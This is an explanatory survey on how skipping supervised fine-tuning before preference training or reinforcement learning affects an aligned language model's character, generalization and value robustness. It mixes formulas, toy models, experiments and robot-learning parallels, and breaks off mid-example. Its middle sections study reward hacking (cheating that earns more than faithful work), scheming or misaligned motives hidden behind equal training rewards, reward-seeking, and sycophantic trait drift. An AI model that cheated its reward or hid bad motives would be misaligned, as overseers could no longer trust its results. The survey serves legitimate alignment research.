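# Does skipping supervised fine-tuning change the character and robustness of aligned models?

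## What supervised fine-tuning does, and what skipping it means

A large language model usually becomes an assistant in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate example answers. They then train it on judgments that one answer is better than another, or on rewards from a program that checks its work. Some developers have skipped SFT and gone straight from pretraining to preferences or rewards. The question is whether skipping SFT changes how the model talks, what opinions it voices, how well its behaviour carries over to situations its training never covered, how smoothly the training runs, and how firmly the model keeps its values when someone argues with it or trains it further.

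Few studies compare the character and robustness of the same model trained with and without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so most of the evidence is indirect. Mathematical models can show how a starting point constrains later training, but they rely on assumptions that don't hold for real models. Robot-control researchers have long studied a related question, whether to begin reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour, but robots have no opinions for training to change. Controlled experiments on language models are more relevant, though many of them measure mathematical ability or general helpfulness. Other researchers measure one model's values after each stage of its training. Some released models skipped or shortened SFT, but their developers usually changed many other things at the same time.

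### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining. Given a question, it continues the text. The RLHF Book's web chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completes an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, and eventually gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, also names Bush, but it adds only the dates of his two terms and stops.

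Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, saw the same split between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 3B, a much smaller model. The contrast is less clear than it was, however. Lambert notes in lecture slides that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the late-pretraining data mixture, which can include instructions with their answers.

SFT changes the habit by showing the model instructions paired with good answers and raising the probability of those answers. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how a model's values move during training, gives the loss in its standard form:

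$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *x* is an instruction, *y* the example answer, *D* the dataset, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to *y* after reading *x*. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the logarithm of this probability is a sum with one term per token. A token in the example answer adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.99.

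This is the formula of pretraining with different data. Developers usually leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers, not questions. The formula doesn't rank one answer above another, so a mediocre demonstration counts as much as an excellent one, and no example shows the model what to avoid. Demonstrations are also expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to write down. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

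### Rewards, penalties and groups of answers

Preference training uses those comparisons. In its classic form, developers first train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

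The preferred answer is *y_w* and the rejected one is *y_l*. Scores of 2 and 1 mean a predicted 73% chance that people will choose the first answer. Training minimises −log σ(score of *y_w* − score of *y_l*) over all comparisons in the dataset. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because only the gaps between scores matter.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model (the "policy", in that field's vocabulary) to earn high scores. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy free to chase its scores will find the flaws. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of some earlier model, the reference policy:

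$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Lambert explains that, with the two distributions in this order, the penalty is largest when the trained model often produces something the reference almost never would. The objective's exact solution is a reweighted version of the reference policy, which is one reason the choice of reference matters so much.

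For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. This is called verifiable-reward RL. A common algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it. Each answer's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that every token in the answer gets the same weight. If one of four answers is correct and the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, the correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are correct, each correct answer gets only +1, so rare successes count for more. If none is correct, every answer scores the average and the model learns nothing from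 the problem. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of GRPO on tasks that are much too hard or much too easy, and also when the model's answers have become too alike.

That last condition concerns entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. A model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time has an entropy of 1 bit on that question. If it answers "yes" 99 times in 100, its entropy is 0.08 bits.

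A related quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a pass@1 of 10% and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@8 of 57%. If it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, its pass@8 is about 8%. This matters when SFT is skipped, because pass@8 is the chance that GRPO, using groups of eight, samples any correct answer to reinforce. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k at large *k* also helps to separate two effects of training that look alike on a leaderboard. Training may make a model reliably solve problems it could already solve sometimes, which raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large *k* unchanged, or it may let the model solve new problems.

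The source of the answers also matters. If a model writes two recipes for boiled eggs and a rater picks one, the pair is on-policy data for that model. Recipes from a cookbook or another model are off-policy. Whether data is on-policy depends on the model it is used with, so answers that an SFT model wrote are on-policy for that model but off-policy for the base model it came from.

### Where the usual order came from

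SFT-first training, in which models learn from demonstrations before preferences, became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a method from earlier work on summarization to the full range of things customers typed into GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

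During SFT, a model's ability to imitate demonstrations is only loosely related to how much people prefer its outputs. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the training data, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues still trained them for sixteen passes, because the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept rising.

Their baselines were GPT-3 with and without a helpful prompt, SFT alone, and GPT-3 tuned on two public collections of language tasks. None of these went straight from GPT-3 to reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what SFT contributes, though it is good evidence that preference training adds something to SFT. Later developers kept SFT before preference training for practical reasons, which *Value Drifts* gives as more stable training and better overall performance.

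### What the imitation stage supplies

SFT does three jobs at once. The most basic is teaching the model the format of a conversation, including when to stop. Developers wrap conversations in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's, and a base model may have seen little or nothing of this pattern. According to Barolo, pretraining documents end with a special stop marker, so a base model has learned to stop at the end of a document but not at the end of an answer. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, the reader trains a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on human-written examples and prints its answers every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers concisely and ends cleanly.

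Format takes little training to teach, but skipping it could cause problems during reinforcement learning. Developers normally cap the length of answers at that stage, and Lambert warns that answers cut off at the cap look unlike anything the reward model trained on and get unpredictable scores. A base model that has not learned to end its answers could have this problem from the first step.

SFT also sets a persona. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers, and a base model can continue as any of them. SFT data contains mostly one, a competent and polite assistant, and after enough of it the template's markers alone make the model respond as that assistant. It is less clear how much of a model's final character comes from SFT. Lambert attributes the basic question-and-answer manner to SFT and the warmth and polish to preference training. Barolo links preference training to a tendency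 to agree with the user, since raters reward agreeable answers. A model that skips SFT will therefore still acquire a character from the preference data, the rewards and the speakers it most readily imitates after pretraining.

Finally, SFT supplies the reference policy and, directly or indirectly, the starting point for the other three networks that run during classic preference training. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe these networks in *NeMo-Aligner*, a software toolkit from the chip company Nvidia. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and the reference policy is the SFT model itself. The reward model typically starts from the SFT model with a scoring layer on top. The fourth network, which estimates expected reward during training, starts from the reward model.

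Using a base model instead of an SFT model as the reference changes the effect of the KL penalty. Suppose an SFT model gives a certain short, direct answer 60% of the time, the base model gives it 1% of the time, and training raises the figure to 90%. Each time the trained model produces that answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. That logarithm is about 0.4 with the SFT model as the reference and about 4.5 with the base model. The penalty for the same behaviour is about eleven times as large with the base model, so keeping β the same in both runs does not keep the constraint the same.

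### Ways of leaving it out

People mean different things by skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One meaning is direct-from-base training, in which the base model goes straight into preference training or reinforcement learning without an imitation stage.

Preference training on a base model often uses DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. The base model then serves as its own reference. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), for instance, uses whatever state the model starts in as the reference. Training still includes good answers, usually written by somebody else, but the loss rewards only the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that DPO alone often failed to beat a large model trained only with SFT, and that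 it needed to start from an SFT model to work well.

Reinforcement learning on a base model may use no example answers. Instead, the model learns from the scores its own attempts receive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case.

Other methods combine imitation and preference learning in a single stage, and papers sometimes present them as doing away with SFT. The main example is ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). *The Art of (Mis)alignment* gives its loss as the SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a weighted term that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. With the weight at zero, this is ordinary SFT. ORPO removes the separate stage and the reference policy, but it skips SFT only partially, because every example still trains the model to imitate a good answer token by token. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* reports that ORPO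 seems less dependent than DPO on an SFT starting point, probably because ORPO's loss already includes SFT. Versions of DPO that add a likelihood term on the preferred answer are also only partial skips. Results from these methods can show whether imitation needs a separate stage, but they provide little evidence about models trained without any imitation.

Whether SFT can be skipped entirely depends largely on how often the base model already does something worth reinforcing. Shen and colleagues call SFT an important prerequisite because a base model is very unlikely to produce answers that follow the user's instructions. Lambert makes a similar point about most of the standard pipeline, but also observes that current base models can go directly into reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and improve on a broad set of reasoning tests.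 These positions are compatible because the base model's chance of success, and how easily that success can be recognised, vary by task. The model may solve a mathematics problem one time in ten, and a program can recognise the correct answer even in clumsy prose. But it may almost never respond to a delicate personal question like a considerate assistant, and the reward model that has to recognise such a response may never have been trained on text so rough.

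### What would count as a difference

| Property | What would count as a difference | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Different habits of tone, format, opinion, refusal or persona on ordinary prompts | Length and formatting counts, refusal rates, opinion questionnaires, raters' labels on each answer |
| Generalization | One model keeps more of its performance or behaviour under distribution shift, when test situations differ from the training ones | The same test under changed rules, topics, languages or users, compared with the familiar version |
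| Stability | One run climbs steadily while the other swings or collapses | Reward, entropy and KL divergence throughout training; the spread across repeated runs |
| Value robustness | One model's values shift less in new situations, under pressure or after more training | Value-laden questions in unfamiliar settings, hostile or persistent prompting, the same questions again after further fine-tuning |

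Character tests need prompts that elicit the behaviour being measured. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors record whether each answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment, which is data a study of character needs. But on real customer prompts, such answers were too rare to show significant differences between models.

Generalization can involve new people as well as new tasks. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training group 72.4% of the time and those of an unfamiliar group slightly less often, 69.6% of the time. Lambert describes a sharper test, a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as ten during training and as eleven, twelve and thirteen afterwards. Success on this test shows that a skill carries over to new rules, but it doesn't show that honesty would carry over too.

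To assess stability, researchers should look for policy collapse, a sharp loss of performance during training from which the model does not fully recover. They should also track entropy, because it can fall towards zero while reward still looks healthy. Value robustness measures how firmly a model holds its values, not whether those values are good. A model that keeps a bad value under every kind of pressure scores well, so a study also has to report which values the model held to begin with.

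### The experiment that would answer the question

The cleanest test would train two assistants from the same base model and preference data, one with an SFT stage first and one without. It would then compare the values they act on in situations that neither SFT nor preference training covered. A third model trained with SFT alone would show how much of any difference was already present before preference training.

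A fair comparison of assistants trained with and without SFT needs several controls. The one trained with SFT may do better simply because it saw more good answers. Running SFT on the preferred answers from the same comparisons could address this, since both assistants would then learn from identical text. The preference data should not favour either assistant. In the InstructGPT work, most of the compared answers came from SFT models, so they were on-policy for a model trained with SFT and would have been off-policy for one trained without it. Both assistants could instead learn from answers written by a third model, or each could generate its own for the same judge to score. Any reward model should be the same for both. The comparison should also be run at several KL penalty settings, because the effect of a given setting depends heavily on the reference model.

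The contents of the base model's pretraining data should also be known. If they included thousands of assistant conversations, the model "without SFT" has already had a diluted form of SFT. The two assistants should be about equally competent when their values are first tested, because a model that rambles or ignores a questionnaire's format will look as if it has unstable values even if it just hasn't learned to answer questions properly. After the first round of tests, both should go through the same further training and be tested again on the same questions, with enough repeated runs to distinguish a real difference from chance.

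*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the right comparison for this question: SFT only, DPO only, and SFT followed by DPO, all from the same pretrained model. But its tasks are detecting paraphrases and continuing a text. The preferred answer is the correct label in the first task and the reference continuation in the second, where the rejected answer is a continuation written by a model. Results on these tasks can show whether the two stages help each other, but they don't show how skipping SFT affects character or robustness, because neither task gives a model occasion to express a value or abandon one.

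## Mathematical models of how the starting point shapes later training

When preference training or reinforcement learning begins, a language model already produces some behaviours more often than others. It may answer candidly most of the time, occasionally flatter the user, and almost never refuse. Mathematical models of training show how these starting frequencies affect the language model's behaviour after training. Most of them reduce the language model to a few possible behaviours, each with a starting probability and a reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one way to set the starting probabilities. If it is skipped, training starts from the probabilities that pretraining produced.

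### The best policy under a KL penalty

Preference training usually maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If a model could represent any distribution over answers, the best one for a prompt *x* would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides, solve for the reward, and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

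$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training cannot change *Z*(*x*) because it depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose candid answers earn a reward of 1 and evasive ones earn 0, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a candid answer by *e*², or about 7.4. A model that starts out candid 2% of the time ends near 13%, while one that starts at 60% ends near 92%. The reward and the penalty are the same for both. A smaller β closes most of this gap, though a very rare behaviour still lags behind:

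| Share of candid answers at the start | Final share, β = 0.5 | Final share, β = 0.2 | Final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 2% | 13% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 92% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Two equally rewarded behaviours keep their original ratio at every value of β, because training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. If raters like brisk and warm answers equally, and the reference policy produces three brisk answers for every warm one, the optimal policy does too. So an assistant keeps the SFT model's ratio between equally rewarded behaviours if that model is its reference, and the pretrained model's ratio if it is trained directly from the base model.

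The formula describes the optimum that ideal training would reach, but not how the model changes along the way. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and a neural network can't adjust each answer independently of the rest.

### Without the penalty, the commoner behaviour pulls ahead

The route matters more when there is no penalty, because many different policies can then earn the maximum reward. The AI safety group Geodesic explored this case in July 2026 with toy models of three actions. Each action *i* has an adjustable parameter θ_i, and a softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities:

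$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Here *J* is the policy's current average reward, and an action's advantage, *r_i* − *J*, is how much better it is than that average. Each action's parameter changes in proportion to the action's advantage times its current probability. Two equally good actions have the same advantage, but training reinforces the more common one more strongly because the model samples it more often.

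Take two approaches to a task that both earn 1, while failure earns 0. The model starts with approach A 20% of the time and approach B 10% of the time, and fails in the remaining 70%. The average reward is 0.3, so both approaches have an advantage of 0.7, but A's parameter moves by 0.14 and B's by only 0.07 for each unit of step size. Following these dynamics in very small steps gives the following shares:

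| | Approach A | Approach B | Failure | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 to 1 |
| When 90% of attempts succeed | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| When 99% of attempts succeed | 92% | 7% | 1% | 14 to 1 |

Under the KL penalty, the best policy would have kept the ratio at two to one.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a model that is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only the weights. Proposition 2.1 assumes continuous gradient ascent and rewards that are not all equal. Under these assumptions, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward goes to zero. If two policies both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's strictly increases.

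Whether the ratio grows depends on how the model stores its probabilities. If each update moved a parameter by the advantage, not the advantage times the probability, the ratio of A to B would stay at two to one. A language model is far more complicated than either version, and Geodesic lists other parameterisations among the questions still to study.

Chance can also decide the outcome, since real training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled answers. Geodesic simulated this with an algorithm closely related to GRPO. Runs that began with two equally good actions at equal probability ended up favouring different actions, depending on what the model sampled early in training. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the variation between runs.

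Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, found something similar in an informal experiment on a real model. The experiment ran GRPO 60 times from the same copy of Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with the same prompts in the same order. The resulting personas included a Party loyalist, one that expressed love for the universe and one that produced hyphenated word salad. But each model also set its own reward, from 0 to 9, so the runs may have diverged partly because their reward standards diverged. Even so, a researcher who trains one assistant with SFT and one without could easily mistake luck for an effect of SFT.

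### Traits that rise without earning any reward

A trait can also spread because it tends to appear in successful answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, the equation is

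$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

*T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is the amount of it in a particular answer, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones are formal in tone, so 40% of all answers are formal. An update then doubles the share of correct answers to 40% without changing how formal the correct and wrong answers are. The share of formal answers rises to 50%, although the reward does not depend on tone. If correct and wrong answers had been equally formal at the start, the same update would have left the tone unchanged.

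SFT can therefore affect later drift by changing how common a trait is and which other traits accompany it. Demonstrations from one careful, formal writer might make every answer formal, whether good or bad, which would leave no variation in formality for this kind of selection to act on. A base model that imitates many kinds of writers may be formal mainly when it imitates people who know the answer.

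Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then measured how often the trained model switched to a wrong answer because a user suggested it. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The equation's running total closely matched the measured change.

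Despite that match, the equation can account for a change only after it has happened, because computing ω requires the models from both before and after the update. Every run also started from the same instruction-tuned model, so the experiment shows that an unrewarded habit can take over, but not whether SFT makes that more or less likely.

### When cheating pays better than honest work

The competing behaviours so far have earned the same reward, but Geodesic also modelled a case in which the worse behaviour earns more. When the model attempts tasks faithfully, it is only capable enough to succeed on 80% of them, so these attempts earn 0.8 on average. It can also cheat by getting the reward without doing the task, which always earns 1.

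The model learns to cheat if cheating and faithful work start out equally common, but it learns to work faithfully first if cheating starts out rare enough. Suppose it attempts 20% of tasks faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, cheats on 1% for a reward of 1, and earns no reward on the other 79%. The average reward across all tasks is 0.17, so cheating has the larger advantage, 0.83 against 0.63. But faithful work is 20 times as common, so the parameter for faithful work gets an update about 15 times as large.

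Faithful work loses its lead if training continues. Once the failures are gone and the model works faithfully 99% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Faithful work then earns slightly less than the average and cheating earns much more, so each further update shifts probability towards cheating. The shift is slow at first because the model rarely cheats. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that had settled on faithful work eventually switched to cheating when training continued.

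A good starting point delays the spread of cheating. If cheating makes up 0.1% of attempts instead of 1% when the failures disappear, it needs about nine times as many updates to reach half of all attempts. But in simulations with sampling noise, even a start that looked safe carried some risk, because a run could sample cheating by chance early on and keep reinforcing it.

A KL penalty can turn this delay into lasting protection. With β at 0.05, the reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of cheating over faithful work by *e*⁴, or about 55. If the reference policy cheats in 1% of its successful attempts, the policy that maximises the penalised reward cheats in about 36%. If the reference cheats in 0.1%, the figure is about 5%, and more training doesn't raise it. So an SFT stage that makes cheating rarer helps most when later training keeps the SFT model as the reference for a KL penalty.

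Geodesic's example holds the model's honest ability fixed at 80%. If training also made the model better at the tasks, the advantage of cheating would shrink, and at 100% it would vanish. The advantage would remain on tasks that are too hard for the model.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

Rewards normally depend on what a model does, not why it does it. A model might finish a coding task because it is trying to help the user or to get a high score. If both motives lead to the same code, the reward is the same. "Motive" here means a pattern of reasoning that influences behaviour in many situations, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

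Geodesic modelled how the starting point shapes later training using three patterns of reasoning. An ineffective pattern usually fails. An aligned pattern usually succeeds, both in training and in new situations. A misaligned pattern succeeds just as often in training but behaves badly in new situations. Each pattern's reward is its success rate in training, so the aligned and misaligned patterns earn equal rewards, and whichever is more common at the start increases its lead. Geodesic ran three simulations that differed only in the starting balance between these two patterns. The training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with more aligned than misaligned reasoning did well in new situations.

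Suppose, for illustration, that the aligned and misaligned patterns both succeed on 90% of training tasks, but that on new tasks the aligned pattern succeeds 90% of the time and the misaligned one 10%. A model whose reasoning is 90% aligned and 10% misaligned would succeed on 82% of the new tasks, and a model with the reverse proportions would succeed on 18%, even though both score 90% on the training tasks.

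This is the clearest theoretical reason to think that skipping SFT could affect a model's values without affecting its scores, so a developer can't tell whether the values changed by comparing reward curves. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a related point about exploration, which determines which motives are ever tested against the reward.

It is less certain how often bad motives stay completely hidden. Geodesic notes that a scheming model will sometimes defect during training, so a scheming motive may predict the rewarded behaviour less well than an honest one. Honest motives could then become more common even from a small initial share. The argument that the starting point matters is strongest when two motives produce exactly the same behaviour in training, and it weakens as soon as one of them earns the model less reward.

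### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues observed this kind of selection in a language model. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, to behave as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. Both characters saw the same multiple-choice science questions, some labelled "Distribution: A" and some "Distribution: B". Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while Bob did the reverse. Each response began with the character's name, so the researchers could see which one the model had chosen.

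The SFT data contained 1,500 transcripts, which paired each of 375 questions with both labels and both characters. After SFT, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label. Barzdukas and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. Over five runs, accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on average. Accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0 because the model now answered almost everything as Alice, who refuses B questions.

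Training hadn't erased any of the model's science knowledge. Its final accuracy on A was close to the original Gemma model's 65%, and the B questions were just the A questions with a different label. Training on B instead of A produced the opposite result, with Bob becoming dominant. Larger models, including Gemma 3 27B, showed the same pattern.

Barzdukas and colleagues measured accuracy, including the starting value of 0.40, by always taking the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two characters. When they sampled responses at random in a preliminary check, accuracy on A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, about what one would expect if the model went from being Alice half the time to being Alice all the time.

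Another version used planted policies that depended on the year mentioned in the prompt. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Training on 2026 tasks then fixed its performance on those tasks but not on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept correcting the model on current tasks would always leave the next year's behaviour uncorrected.

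The researchers deliberately planted these mixtures, using characters that each paired good behaviour with bad. The experiment shows that SFT can set up a model so that later reinforcement learning makes it worse in situations outside training. It doesn't show that ordinary SFT does this, or that a base model is free of similar pairings. The model could have learned to be Alice on A questions without settling on a character for B questions, but the character it learned carried over to prompts it had never trained on. This result seems likely to matter beyond the artificial setting. If real personas work the same way, rewarding one on mathematics problems could change how the model handles personal advice.

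### Good answers have to be likely enough to find

The models above assume that the good behaviour has a reasonable chance of appearing. Researchers use the term coverage for how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. If a good answer appears once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains one about 0.8% of the time, so training needs around 125 groups to find the first. If it appears once in a million attempts, training needs around 125,000 groups.

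Small improvements in coverage can compound over a long answer. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If SFT raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts. A short SFT stage that teaches little more than how to lay out an answer could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning gets started.

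Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied algorithms that use a pretrained model by drawing samples from it. They proved that poor coverage sets a minimum computing time for every such algorithm. Even an algorithm that needs few reward labels must spend computing time finding good answers that the model rarely produces. Their proof applies to a simplified class of models whose probabilities depend on a linear function of known features.

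However, a base model may already have the coverage it needs. In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect, and that coverage can improve faster than the prediction loss would suggest. Since SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the argument applies to both. SFT adds data concentrated on the answers developers want. But because probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of demonstrated answers lowers that of others, some of which may be better.

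*Select and Improve* (2026) offers some support for the idea that pretraining supplies many of the strategies that models later use. In its experiments, the model learned through reinforcement learning to apply different strategies from its pretraining data to different problems. Choosing among strategies sometimes contributed more to performance than improving them. This favours skipping SFT only where the pretraining data already includes good strategies.

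Coverage affects how easily a model learns bad behaviour as well as good. A base model that rarely solves a problem is harder to teach to solve it, and one that rarely finds a way to cheat is harder to teach to cheat for the same reason.

### How varied training can outweigh a rare start

A behaviour's starting frequency may matter less when training covers many different tasks. The post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to get a high reward and acting on that reasoning. In each training environment, the model being trained can reason about the reward or rely on skills specific to the task. It can improve at both, and what it learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

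The post assumes that reward-seeking helps performance on average and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. Under these assumptions, adding environments makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail and can make up for a lower starting frequency. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold cut in the starting frequency requires multiplying the number of environments by about the same factor to compensate.

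This possibility matters for developers who hope that SFT will suppress reward-seeking, because frontier models train on very varied tasks. The post describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing to help a model that is reasoning about the reward. Many harmless skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over well between environments.

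Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more formal framework, called trait selection decomposition, which breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it across several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

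Evidence about whether this happens in practice is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI found that reward-seeking grew during the training of OpenAI's o3, but vigji could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

### What SFT changes, and what skipping it leaves to pretraining

These results give developers a reason to use SFT that is largely separate from competence. SFT lets them choose which behaviours are common before the reward starts amplifying them. If honest and manipulative answers would earn the same reward, it is better to start with a model that gives mostly honest ones. This is especially valuable when good and bad motives earn the same reward, because more reward training won't correct a bad balance.

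The same results show how SFT could do harm. Developers usually choose demonstrations because they are good answers to particular prompts, and nobody checks the answers for every habit they contain. If the writers were slightly too eager to agree, SFT would make that habit common, and later training could make it even more common. Demonstrations written by another model could pass on that model's habits in the same way.

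Skipping SFT avoids the demonstrators' habits, but later training then starts from the base model's mixture of personas. That mixture reflects the pretraining text, which increasingly includes text about AI or written by it. It is probably more varied than the mixture after SFT, so the reward can reinforce a wider range of personas. Chance early in training also has more influence over which of several equally rewarded personas becomes dominant. Whether the result is better depends on what the two mixtures contain, which cannot be derived mathematically.

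The models also don't show how large the effect is in a real assistant. That depends on how common each tendency is at the start, how strongly it correlates with reward, how long training lasts and how strong the penalty is. Geodesic proposes an experiment that would measure part of this. Researchers would use SFT to give a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning. They would vary how often the habit appears at the start, run the same reinforcement learning each time, and measure how often it appears afterward.

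## Robot-control experiments: what happens when a pretrained policy goes online

A robot that learns only by trial and error learns slowly and can damage itself or its surroundings. Roboticists therefore often use offline-to-online reinforcement learning, which first trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour (offline), then improves it using data from its own actions (online). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning has the same structure, with demonstrations as the recordings and the SFT model as the starting policy.

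The switch often goes badly. Performance can fall as soon as online training begins, sometimes to zero, and it doesn't always recover.

### How a robot loses a skill it already had

Many robot-learning algorithms train two networks. One, the policy, chooses actions. The other estimates the value function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the expected total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated values, so errors in the estimates cause errors in behaviour.

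The value network learns largely from its own later estimates. Suppose action *a* earns an immediate reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, where the policy would choose *a*′. Training then shrinks the squared gap

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\big]\Big)^2$$

where γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If the estimate for the new state is wrong, the error spreads back to the action that led there.

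Take a robot arm that has learned from recordings to push a peg into a hole:

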